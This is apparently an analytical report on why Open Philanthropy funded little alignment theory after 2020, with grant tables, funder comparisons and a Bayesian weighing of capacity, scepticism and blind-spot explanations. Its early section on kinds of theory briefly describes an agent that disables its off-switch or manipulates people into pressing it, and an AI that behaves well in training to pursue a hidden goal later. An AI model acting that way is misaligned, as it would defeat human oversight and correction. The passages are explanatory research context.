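# Why Open Philanthropy left most alignment theory after 2020 to smaller funders

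## Open Philanthropy, alignment theory and the funding gap in question

Open Philanthropy is an American organisation that advises wealthy donors and recommends grants on their behalf. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. This report uses the older name because most of the decisions discussed here came before the change, but the organisation's recent documents use the new one.

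Most AI safety research today is experimental, meaning that researchers train or test AI models and measure what happens. A smaller part, alignment theory, is mathematical or conceptual research, done mainly without experiments on current models, on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Since 2020, funders much smaller than Open Philanthropy have supported most alignment theory. Grantmakers, critics and researchers disagree about why.

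### The funder and its donors

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that the couple chose this arrangement instead of hiring their own foundation staff. Open Philanthropy still serves Good Ventures as "outsourced foundation staff", in the words of Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are*, and has directed over $7 billion in grants since 2014. Other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), but Open Philanthropy's *Governance* stated in 2025 that Tuna and Moskovitz accounted for most of the grantmaking and covered the running costs. Tuna also chairs the board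 of the company that employs the grantmakers, and Moskovitz is a member, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

A grant usually starts when a staff member, the investigator, identifies a person or organisation worth supporting. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator holds a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, an investigation follows, which typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then argues for the grant in a fuller write-up, which senior staff approve or reject. If they approve it, Open Philanthropy sends a formal recommendation to a funder, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks and makes the final decision. Over 99.5% of the grants that Open Philanthropy's staff approved have been paid.

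In practice, Open Philanthropy's staff therefore make nearly all the funding decisions, many of them before anyone has applied, because they find most grantees themselves and only occasionally hold open calls. A line of research that no investigator follows closely can go unfunded without ever being rejected. The 99.5% figure is weaker evidence about how much the donors' own preferences matter, because staff would have had little reason to recommend a grant they expected Good Ventures to refuse.

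Open Philanthropy has made grants in AI safety since 2015, and the sums have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and forecasts over $1 billion for 2026. Those totals cover security and fieldbuilding (training people and drawing them into the field) as well as research. A separate technical AI safety team chooses the research grants, and its share is smaller. Jake Mendel, a member of that team, put it at $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025 in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025).

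### Three kinds of alignment theory

An experiment can show that an AI system behaves well in a test, but it is harder to know whether the system will keep behaving well in situations that nobody can test in advance. Theorists look for principled reasons to expect that it will. Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation that launched in 2026, gives this as its reason for investing in theory alongside experiments. Theorists take at least three approaches, and funders have treated them differently.

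**Agent foundations** is the study of idealised reasoning and decision-making. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed it first. Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest expected score on some goal. A typical question is whether anyone can write down a goal that makes the agent do useful work and still let people switch it off. If being switched off scores lower than carrying on, the agent gains by disabling the switch. If it scores higher, the agent gains by getting someone to press the switch. Making the two scores equal removes both incentives, but then the agent has no reason to keep the switch working. The puzzle does not depend on how the agent is built, so defenders of this research think an answer would last, while critics doubt that it would help with today's systems.

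Researchers working on the **theory of neural networks** study the systems that companies actually train, and try to prove or predict how they behave. For example, a network might give a disastrous answer to one input in ten billion. A million random tests would have about a one in 10,000 chance of catching the fault, yet a service handling a billion requests a day would produce it about once every ten days. Low-probability estimation is the problem of estimating the chance of such a failure from the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), without waiting for it to happen. It belongs to a programme known as heuristic arguments, associated with the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Another programme is singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that the research group Timaeus has used to study how networks develop during training and how they generalise.

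**Conceptual work on AI risk** proceeds by argument, usually without theorems. For example, researchers ask whether an AI system that had learned the wrong goal would behave well during training so that it could pursue that goal later. To do so, the system would have to understand that it is in training, care about what happens afterwards, and expect good behaviour now to protect its goal. Researchers can argue over each of these conditions separately and test some of them.

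The borders between these fields are loose. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Theorists use complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to work out what a judge of limited ability could safely conclude. The theorems need not mention neural networks, but the work is closest to the theory of neural networks because it aims to guarantee that a training method leads to safe behaviour under stated assumptions. Resolution classifies agent foundations under game theory.

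### The smaller funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) dates from 2019 and mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It relies on part-time evaluators who change from round to round; the 2025 round had twelve (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Each evaluator states how valuable further money would be to each applicant, and an algorithm turns those valuations into recommended grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

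The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. By the time it closed in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds, which has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. The outgoing managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that the fund had relied largely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it supported and a minority of their time on grants.

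Manifund, which opened in 2023, is a platform where anyone can post a project and publicly ask for money. It also gives individual experts, called regrantors, their own budgets to grant as they see fit. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

The difference in size is large. The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which warns that many of its numbers are best guesses. The averages are calculated from these figures by division.

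| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $409 million | 232 | about $1.8 million |
| SFF | $35 million | 88 | about $400,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 144 | about $40,000 |
| LTFF | $1.2 million | 20 | about $60,000 |

Open Philanthropy's total here is higher than its own figure of $351 million because Manifund counted two funds in full, one of which also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. The LTFF's total is unusually low compared with the $5 million to $6 million a year it had given through 2024. On these numbers, the three smaller funders together gave about a tenth as much as Open Philanthropy, across all the subjects they support.

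### The pattern and its limits

The gap is widest in agent foundations. Open Philanthropy earlier funded this work, chiefly through MIRI. It sent MIRI's research to outside experts for review in 2016 and made its last large grant to the institute in 2020. Since then, researchers in the field have depended mainly on the smaller funders and on individual donors. The sums can be very small, such as the $79,000 that SFF recommended for the Agent Foundations Field Network in 2025, according to a copy of its grant list on the aggregator site Longterm Wiki.

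The theory of neural networks has a more mixed funding history. Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors. Open Philanthropy made larger commitments later. In May 2025 it recommended $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and complexity theory, according to Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin*. The following year it approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also made its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, to Resolution, which Timaeus had joined by then.

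The Resolution grant is hard to classify. It pays for experiments and computing as well as theory, and $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution lists agent foundations among the areas that interest it, but plans to cover only some of them at first. The grant therefore does much to close the funding gap in neural network theory but may do little for agent foundations.

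Conceptual work on AI risk fits the pattern least well, because Open Philanthropy employed people to write it. Ajeya Cotra wrote her forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive as a member of staff, as did Joe Carlsmith his long reports on power-seeking and scheming AI. Independent writers on the same questions were probably more likely to turn to the LTFF or Manifund, whose grants are the right size for one person's salary.

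The two groups of funders have also begun to share a donor. According to Manifund, Moskovitz is paying for $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn is paying for the rest. The two groups were much more separate for most of the years since 2020.

### Why one funder's absence matters

The clearest effect is on the amount of money available. If Open Philanthropy had put 5% of its 2025 AI safety spending into agent foundations, that would have been about $17.6 million, half of what SFF gave in total that year. Smaller funders could not plausibly match even a modest change in Open Philanthropy's policy.

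Open Philanthropy's choices also influence other donors. A donor with no time to learn the mathematics may reason that Open Philanthropy has more AI grantmakers than anyone else, so a subject it doesn't fund is probably weak. That is sensible if the staff studied the research and rejected it. But if nobody had time to look, the lack of funding is almost no evidence about the research's quality. Outsiders can seldom tell which happened, because funders rarely publish their refusals, let alone the proposals they never sought.

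Other donors may make the opposite mistake and assume that a funder spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety must already be covering theory. The usual labels encourage this. *Closing the LTFF* notes that the field had changed since 2017 and that other grantmakers now ran high-volume programmes in "technical AI safety", though it also gives other reasons for closing the fund, including legal difficulties and better uses of the managers' time. But a programme with that label can spend almost nothing on agent foundations.

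A small field also loses people. EA Funds points out that applicants who cannot get money in time may settle for a PhD or a safe job. When only a few dozen people work on a subject, a handful of such decisions can prevent a research group from forming, and a funder that prefers to make large grants to established organisations will later find nothing of the right size to support. When Resolution launched, it wrote that no large AI alignment organisation focused on theory, and that a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams was one of the things holding funders back. Much can depend on the first small grant. Timaeus started with $143,000 and grew over three years into one of the two groups behind Resolution, and Manifund argues that this success alone justified everything it had spent on regranting. However, Manifund chose this example to raise money, and the example doesn't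 account for the theory groups that started equally small and failed.

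## Three explanations and the evidence that would tell them apart

People usually give one of three explanations for why Open Philanthropy gave so little money to alignment theory: the staff could not get to it, they looked at it and found it unconvincing, or they never saw its merits. Stated this loosely, each explanation fits almost any evidence, and a grantmaker who says they lacked time might mean any of the three.

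*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) advises researchers who are explaining a single case to compare each explanation with specific rivals, not with the claim that it is false. In the paper's example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, we can infer little from a rejected theory proposal until we specify the rival reasons for rejecting it.

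### The explanations stated exactly

The capacity explanation is that Open Philanthropy had no settled objection to theory but either lacked the means to judge it or left it to others. This explanation has three variants.

In the hours variant, someone on the technical AI safety team could judge theory and would have recommended more of it, but ran out of time. A shortage of hours explains why total spending was low, but not why theory did worse than experiments, since a team that is short of time everywhere should fund less of everything. The variant must therefore also claim either that theory was a low priority or that theory grants took more time per dollar. Small grants probably do take more time per dollar, since an investigator would need thirty grants of the LTFF's average size to move as much money as one grant of Open Philanthropy's average size in 2025.

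In the expertise variant, nobody on the team could tell a good theory proposal from a bad one, so nobody could defend a grant to senior colleagues, and hiring more generalists would not have helped. In the other-funders variant, the staff stayed out because they believed SFF, the LTFF and Manifund were better placed to find and support theorists. This variant is false if the staff gave little thought to what those funders were doing, or knew those funders could not afford the work.

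The scepticism explanation is that the staff, or advisers they relied on, examined the main theoretical programmes, understood the arguments for them, and concluded that another dollar would do more good if spent on experiments. This explanation doesn't require them to have thought theory worthless, but it does imply that they would have funded little of it even with all the staff they wanted.

The blind-spot explanation is that some identifiable feature of Open Philanthropy's hiring, advice or habits of evaluation kept the staff from fully examining alignment theory, and that a full examination would have led them, by their own standards, to fund more of it. The explanation fails if the staff neglected theory out of habit but would have rejected it anyway after careful study.

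These explanations can be true together. Fairfield and Charman handle this by turning a mixture into a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, such as "mostly capacity", "mostly scepticism" and "both about equally". The mixture may also differ between agent foundations and the theory of neural networks, or between 2021 and 2025, so a single verdict for the whole period could be wrong about every part of it.

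### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what an observer should expect to find in each case.

| Observation | Too few hours | No one able to judge theory | Other funders better placed | Scepticism | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers grow | Theory's share rises | Share rises only if new staff know theory | Share stays low while other funders have money | Share stays low | Share stays low if new staff resemble the old |
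| Examination of rejected theory proposals | Little or none | Some, without a firm verdict | Brief | Thorough, with reasons about the research | Brief, or thorough but missing the main argument |
| Referral of promising proposals | Common | Rare, as nobody can identify them | Routine | Rare | Rare |
| Search for a theory specialist | Possible, but any able recruit would free some time | Yes | No | Unlikely | No |
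| Response to new results | Little change, as views are already favourable | Little change until someone can assess them | Little change | Views move in both directions | Little change, even after results that impress outsiders |
| Independent experts' view of the same proposals | Many deserved funding | Good and bad proposals that staff could not separate | Many deserved funding | Few deserved funding | Many deserved funding |

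Theory's share of the money and the number of theory grants are better measures of the effect of staff growth than total spending. Total spending can rise while staff numbers fall, because one person can renew a few very large grants. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, noted that Open Philanthropy gave considerably more to technical AI safety in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, with fewer full-time-equivalent staff. The effect also depends on who joins. When Coefficient Giving sought more than ten people in 2026 for its teams working on catastrophic risks, it told applicants that most of the roles required no deep technical expertise. People hired without that expertise could relieve a shortage of staff time but not an inability to judge mathematics.

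A search for a theory specialist would favour the expertise variant, though not conclusively, because a sceptical team might also want one person who could check whether its scepticism was still right. Cotra's post listed alignment theory as one subfield in which a new specialist might work, alongside interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. An advertisement open to either kind of specialist is weaker evidence than a search specifically for a theorist.

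New results offer the best chance of telling scepticism from a blind spot, because a sceptic's reasons imply what would change their mind. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), for example, acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques, but added that AI assistants might eventually automate some of it. A grantmaker who mainly worried about the delay should therefore view such research more favourably as AI systems get better at research. If the delay shrank and the grantmaker's view stayed the same, the delay was probably not the real reason.

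### Why the explanations overlap

Coefficient Giving wrote in a late 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, that it had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals because it had too few grantmakers. Grantmakers who triage must decide which proposals deserve their limited time before examining them closely, so they have to rely on some prior opinion of what is likely to be good.

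Economists have measured this effect in other settings. In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2013) answered job and apartment advertisements in the Czech Republic under invented names typical of the ethnic majority or of minorities, then tracked how much employers and landlords read about each applicant. Employers invited only 13% of majority applicants to interview and a smaller share of minority applicants. They were least likely to open résumés from people with Asian-sounding names. Landlords invited 78% of majority applicants and 41% of minority applicants to viewings, but looked more closely at the minority applicants.

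Bartoš and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that reading about someone is worth the effort only if it might change the decision. An employer who rejects nearly everyone expects to reject a weak-looking candidate anyway, and so gains little by reading on. A landlord who accepts most people has more reason to check the doubtful ones. A funder with a high bar faces the employer's problem, although discrimination by ethnicity is very different from a preference between research methods.

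Suppose, for illustration, that an investigation takes 20 hours, and that a grantmaker expects one experimental proposal in five to merit a grant but only one theory proposal in twenty. The grantmaker would then expect to spend 100 hours finding a good experimental grant and 400 hours finding a good theory grant. A busy grantmaker would sensibly read the experimental proposals first and might never reach the theory proposals. The grantmaker could then truthfully report having had no time for theory, although theory was left until last because of the low estimate. That estimate would also go untested, because nobody had read the theory proposals.

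Capacity and judgement are also hard to separate in what the staff have written. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, conceded before the 2025 call that a lack of grantmakers had held the work back too much, but added that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Both statements concern technical safety as a whole, and both can be true, but the number of excellent projects a team finds depends partly on where it looks and what it can recognise. Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2025 that its list of research areas was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", so a topic's place on the list reflects an unknown mix of its merit and the evaluators' backgrounds.

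A funder's expertise also depends on its earlier priorities. If it thinks little of theory, it will not hire theorists, and a few years later it can truthfully say that nobody on the team can assess theory. This effect may be strong here because, according to the job advertisement, Coefficient Giving expects to rely on its grantmakers' own views of individual grants and often of entire research agendas. The variant in which other funders cover theory also depends on how much staff valued theory. Staff who thought agent foundations was one of the most important subjects in the world would hardly have been reassured that SFF had $35 million a year to divide among everything it supports.

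Scepticism can also overlap with a blind spot. A grantmaker who cannot follow a mathematical argument has to judge it by other signs, such as the researcher's reputation, publications at machine-learning conferences, or the opinions of trusted colleagues. If those colleagues all do experiments, the resulting scepticism may still be correct, but nobody has tested it against the best case for theory. One check is to ask the sceptic to set out that case, then ask theorists whether it matches their own. Someone who passes and remains unconvinced is a sceptic in the full sense, while someone who fails may still be right by luck.

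### How the blind-spot explanation can become unfalsifiable

The blind-spot explanation is the easiest of the three to protect from evidence. If Open Philanthropy refuses a theory grant, a critic can blame the blind spot, and if it makes one, the critic can say that the funder has finally noticed what everyone else knew. The critic can also attribute careful reasons for a refusal to narrow advice, or take a shortage of reasons as proof that nobody looked. Because the explanation can fit all four outcomes, none of them supports it.

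This explanation became testable when a commenter on *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* proposed a mechanism after three calls with the funder. The commenter thought most of the grantmakers lacked a detailed understanding of the hardest parts of alignment and were unlikely to gain it from ordinary conversation. Most people who talk to grantmakers want money for a particular project, so grantmakers have reason to discount what they hear. And most people who understand the hard problems can't state the case for experimental work in a way its supporters would accept, which makes them unpersuasive. The commenter guessed that one grantmaker who understood these problems in detail might roughly double the amount of really well-directed money.

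That guess could be wrong. The commenter's mechanism would be doubtful if the funder hired such a person, gave them authority over grants, and found two years later that they had recommended hardly any more theory than their colleagues. It would also be doubtful if theorists with nothing to gain spent a week explaining their work to the staff, agreed that the staff had understood it, and saw no change in the grants.

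A critic could still reply that the new grantmaker wasn't a real theorist, or that senior staff overruled them. Either might be true, but both are new hypotheses, and Fairfield and Charman require anyone who introduces a new hypothesis partway through to restart the analysis with fresh starting probabilities for all the rivals. The critic can't carry over the support that the old mechanism had earned. The same rule applies to the funder's defenders. They can cite understaffing to excuse the neglect of theory at any headcount, and can dismiss any theorem as "not yet relevant to deep learning", unless they say in advance how many staff or what kind of theorem would be enough.

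### An example of weighing one observation

Mendel reports that the technical AI safety team tripled in size in a year and that its total grants roughly tripled too, but the total doesn't show what happened to theory's share. If that share stayed flat while the team tripled, how much should that change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the observation if A is true ÷ chance of it if B is true)

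The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other. The probabilities in this table are illustrative guesses, not estimates from data.

| If this is the true explanation | Chance of a flat share when no new recruit knows theory | Chance of a flat share when one recruit is a theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Too few hours | 20% | 20% |
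| No one able to judge theory | 80% | 20% |
| Other funders better placed | 80% | 80% |
| Scepticism | 80% | 80% |
| Blind spot | 80% | 40% |

If someone starts out thinking the hours variant and scepticism equally likely, and no recruit knows theory, the likelihood ratio is 20% to 80%, or 1:4. The odds therefore move from 1:1 to 1:4, and if those are the only two possibilities, the probability of the hours variant falls from 50% to 20%. It doesn't fall to zero, because new staff might spend their first year renewing old grants.

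However, the flat share is equally likely under scepticism and under a blind spot, at 80% each, so the ratio is one and the odds between them don't change. It therefore supports neither a critic who cites it as proof of a blind spot nor a defender who cites it as proof of considered judgement.

The result changes if one recruit is a theorist, because flat spending then counts against the expertise variant. It also counts against a blind spot, but less strongly, since colleagues with the old habits still have to approve the grants. If each of the five possibilities started at 20%, scepticism and the other-funders variant would each rise to 33%, the blind spot would fall to 17%, and the hours and expertise variants would each fall to 8%. Referral records could then distinguish between scepticism and the other-funders variant.

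A ratio of four to one is only modest evidence. Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels and suggest about 30 decibels, or a ratio of 1,000 to one, for decisive evidence in qualitative research. Four to one is about six decibels, so five independent observations of that strength would together reach 30. But many of the observations are remarks by a handful of colleagues who discuss their work with each other. These are unlikely to be independent, so the second such remark adds much less than the first.

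They also recommend treating the fact that a particular person made a statement as the evidence, rather than the statement itself. An organisation recruiting grantmakers, for example, will stress its shortage of them in job advertisements whether it admires theory, doubts it or has never thought about it. The likelihood ratio of such an advertisement is therefore close to one, even if everything in it is true.

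These numbers are all somewhat arbitrary, as Fairfield and Charman admit of their own method. Assigning them is still useful because it shows where two people disagree. For example, someone who thinks a flat share would be only 30% likely if there were a blind spot has to explain what would have removed the blind spot as the team grew.

### Records and studies that would settle more of the question

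The most informative documents are private. For each theory application it rejected, Open Philanthropy could list who read it, for how long, at what stage it was rejected and why. The reasons should come from notes staff wrote at the time, since reasons given years later may be influenced by later public debate. Open Philanthropy should compile the same information for experimental applications. If staff gave theory applications ten minutes and experimental ones two hours, limited attention is a better explanation than considered scepticism, although why staff prioritised experiments would still need explaining. Even complete files would miss theorists who never applied because they expected to be rejected, so a survey of researchers would also be needed.

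Some of the necessary categories already exist. In a discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), the author, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, listed several reasons why a good organisation might still need money. It might want a wider range of funders, be able to use more money productively but not well enough to clear the funder's bar, have found new uses for money too soon after its last grant for the staff to look again, or still be in the queue. Another participant suggested telling SFF which reason applied to each applicant. If the funder did that for theorists, "below the bar" would indicate scepticism and "in the queue" would indicate a shortage of staff time. SFF would then know which refusals to take as a warning.

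Counting Open Philanthropy's referrals to other funders would directly test whether it left theory to smaller donors because it believed they were better placed to fund it. The count should separate real recommendations from polite suggestions to try elsewhere, and should compare theory with other fields. A funder with that belief should have sent smaller donors its best theory applicants, explained its reasons, and occasionally checked whether the applicants got funding. If Open Philanthropy made no such referrals, the belief probably had little influence on its decisions.

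A blind second review of old proposals could show whether the original judgements were sound. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a study at an American medical school, giving each of 142 researchers 15 anonymous proposals chosen at random from a pool of 150. A similar study for AI safety would mix funded and rejected proposals, both theoretical and experimental, and assign them at random to theorists and deep-learning researchers.

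Both groups of reviewers would need to score both kinds of proposal. Boudreau and colleagues found that experts gave lower scores to work close to their own field, by up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, apparently because they noticed more of its faults. They also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Low scores for theory from theorists alone might therefore mean that they noticed more faults, not that the research was worse. Leaving the theorists out would be no better. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were more biased about projects in their own area but also better informed, and that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

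The second panel would often disagree with Open Philanthropy by chance. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compared the decisions. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted about 15% of those that the other rejected. Of the roughly 3% of papers that one committee chose for special presentation, the other did not choose 89%. A selective funder should therefore expect many reversals even if it has no prejudice. Evidence of a prejudice against theory would have to come from comparing rejected theory proposals with rejected experimental ones. If the panel would have funded 15% of each, there would be no sign of a special problem with theory, but if it would have funded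 40% of the theory and 15% of the experiments, the difference would need explaining.

Reliable scores also require many reviewers. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) calculate from earlier studies that a funder would need six to fifteen per application to reach the usual standard of good reliability. In their own data, from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Reviewers may also agree least about the strongest applications, where agreement would be most useful. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund a weak application more than 80% of the time, but only about a third of the time for the strongest ones. A second review could probably show that many rejected theory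 proposals were poor, if they were, but would be less able to show that a particular few were outstanding.

Agent foundations proposals would be harder to review because the field has only a few dozen people, so reviewers would recognise many of the proposals and some would have written them. Mathematicians from outside AI safety could check whether the reasoning was sound, but not whether a solution would help align a real system. Reviewers should therefore judge separately whether a proposal is sound, how likely it is to succeed, and how useful success would be for systems built with deep learning. If theorists and deep-learning researchers agreed on the first two questions but disagreed about usefulness, the original refusals would look like one side of a real scientific dispute. If both groups favoured proposals that the staff had dismissed, the records of reading time would help show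 whether the staff had lacked time or failed to recognise good work.

Open Philanthropy could also test these explanations by delegating some future grants. The commenter who described the blind spot had sent the funder the names of about ten possible grantmakers, many of whom did not want to leave research but would consider distributing a budget part-time. Delegating a few million dollars to such people for two years would take little staff time and supply the missing expertise. If a lack of staff time or expertise were the obstacle, the staff should welcome the arrangement. If they turned it down because they expected the grants to do little good, that would be evidence of scepticism, whether well informed or not.

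## Grant records: which theoretical work Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy's public grants database lists each grant's recipient, amount, date and usually a sentence or two on its purpose. It is the best evidence of how far Open Philanthropy withdrew from theory. Between 2022 and 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended about $4.9 million in identifiable grants to people and groups working mainly or partly on alignment theory, roughly 2% of its technical AI safety giving in those years. Nearly all of that went to research on neural networks or computational complexity. Agent foundations received very little after a last large grant to MIRI in 2020.

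### The last large grant to MIRI

In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7,703,750 over two years for MIRI's general support, the largest MIRI had ever received. Together with the second half of a 2019 grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of the budget MIRI expected for 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2020). The LTFF gave MIRI $100,000 at about the same time.

Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support chose the amount, not its technical staff. Open Philanthropy names the committee as the grant's investigator and says the figure came from combining the members' judgements. The size of the grant is therefore a poor guide to what the staff's AI specialists thought of agent foundations in 2020. Open Philanthropy also says its view of the pros and cons of funding MIRI had barely changed since its earlier write-ups.

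The MIRI grant was very large for its time. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 recruiting post, Ajeya Cotra estimated technical AI safety giving at about $25 million in 2022, considerably more than in previous years. If all of the MIRI grant counts as technical giving for 2020, it probably made up more than 30% of that year's total. Open Philanthropy did not give MIRI another grant of similar size, and the database does not show whether MIRI asked for one.

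### Theory grants from 2022 to 2025

The next sizeable theory grants went to ARC, which ran the heuristic arguments programme. In March 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 to ARC for general support, saying that ARC aimed to develop alignment strategies that companies could adopt now and that would still work for future systems. In November 2022, it recommended another $1.25 million over two years.

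It is unclear how much of the November grant paid for theory, because in 2022 ARC also had a team testing AI models for dangerous abilities. That team later became a separate organisation, METR. Impala, a directory of grantmakers, lists a single grant made by ARC in 2024, of nearly $4.5 million, and names METR as a recent recipient. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Cotra, who had just begun making grants, was soon working full-time on groups that had lost funding from FTX's charitable fund. If the ARC grant was made to cover such a loss, it is weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy was looking for theory to support.

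Open Philanthropy's largest single theory grant between 2022 and 2025 went to Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. Good Ventures lists it as $1.65 million over three years. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson wrote that the money would pay for students and postdocs to study the interpretability of neural networks, hidden backdoors built with cryptography, and how networks behave on inputs unlike their training data. The group would also act as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with problems in theoretical computer science. Some of his students were already working closely with ARC, founded by his former student Paul Christiano.

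A reader asked Aaronson why theory should matter for alignment when it had contributed so little to the progress of deep learning. Aaronson accepted that theory would play a smaller part than experiment. But he had joined OpenAI in 2022 because he was persuaded that in safety it is no longer enough to try something and see it work, so what people can prove matters even when it lags far behind what is probably true. The grant therefore funded theory that Aaronson himself saw as a supplement to experiments.

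Timaeus, the group that uses singular learning theory, received two grants totalling $1,557,000 in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. That was about eleven times what the Manifund regrantors had given to start the group 17 months earlier. Timaeus also runs experiments, so part of this money paid for work that was not theoretical.

Two much smaller grants come closest to agent foundations. One, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards — Shutdown Problem Contest*, was $75,000 over 18 months for a contest on how to design or train AI systems to avoid the shutdown problem, the off-switch puzzle described earlier. The other was $80,000 to the University of Illinois for Ben Levinstein, a philosopher. Open Philanthropy describes its purpose only as AI alignment research, so the work may or may not have been on agent foundations.

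Other grants count as theory only under a broad definition. PIBBSS runs a summer fellowship in which academics look for parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for it in March 2023, and Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* lists three more grants in April 2025, totalling $1,686,290. Good Ventures also lists $885,000 over two years for AI safety research and fieldbuilding at the University of Texas at Austin, led by the philosopher Christian Tarsney and the computer scientist Brad Knox.

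Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $342,645 for research on alignment and safety, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University — AI Safety Research*. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that investigates whether formal specifications could steer future AI models, received $100,000 to develop proposals, according to Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing — Research Exploration*. The smallest grant, $19,231, supported Adam Jermyn's technical work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn — Independent AI Alignment Research*.

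The table groups these grants by three definitions of theory. The narrow one covers people and projects focused mainly on theory. The middle one adds organisations that combined theory with experiments or model testing, and the wide one adds everything that might plausibly have been partly theoretical.

| Grant | Amount | Definition needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, UT Austin (May 2025, three years) | $1,650,000 | Narrow |
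| ARC (March 2022) | $265,000 | Narrow |
| Ben Levinstein, University of Illinois | $80,000 | Narrow |
| Shutdown problem contest (18 months) | $75,000 | Narrow |
| Timaeus (January 2025) | $1,557,000 | Middle |
| ARC (November 2022, two years) | $1,250,000 | Middle |
| PIBBSS (April 2025) | $1,686,290 | Wide |
| Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox, UT Austin (two years) | $885,000 | Wide |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | $342,645 | Wide |
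| PIBBSS (March 2023) | $239,000 | Wide |
| Atlas Computing | $100,000 | Wide |
| Adam Jermyn | $19,231 | Wide |

The table omits a five-year grant of about $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which mixes theory with machine-learning experiments. Open Philanthropy made the grant in 2021, before the period the table covers, but a generous count of theory funding since 2020 would include part of it. The table also omits a grant to James Payor from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, because that call was for projects on deep learning systems. Payor was listed without a university, while most of the other recipients were professors.

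### Theory's share of technical giving

Theory's share is these sums divided by everything the technical AI safety team gave. Cotra estimated that the team gave about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount in 2023 up to October. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, the latter across more than 200 grants. These figures are higher than the $40 million and $130 million that Open Philanthropy quoted to job applicants before the end of 2025. The four years total at least $253 million.

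| Definition of theory | Total, 2022 to 2025 | Share of $253 million |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $2.07 million | 0.8% |
| Middle | $4.88 million | 1.9% |
| Wide | $8.15 million | 3.2% |

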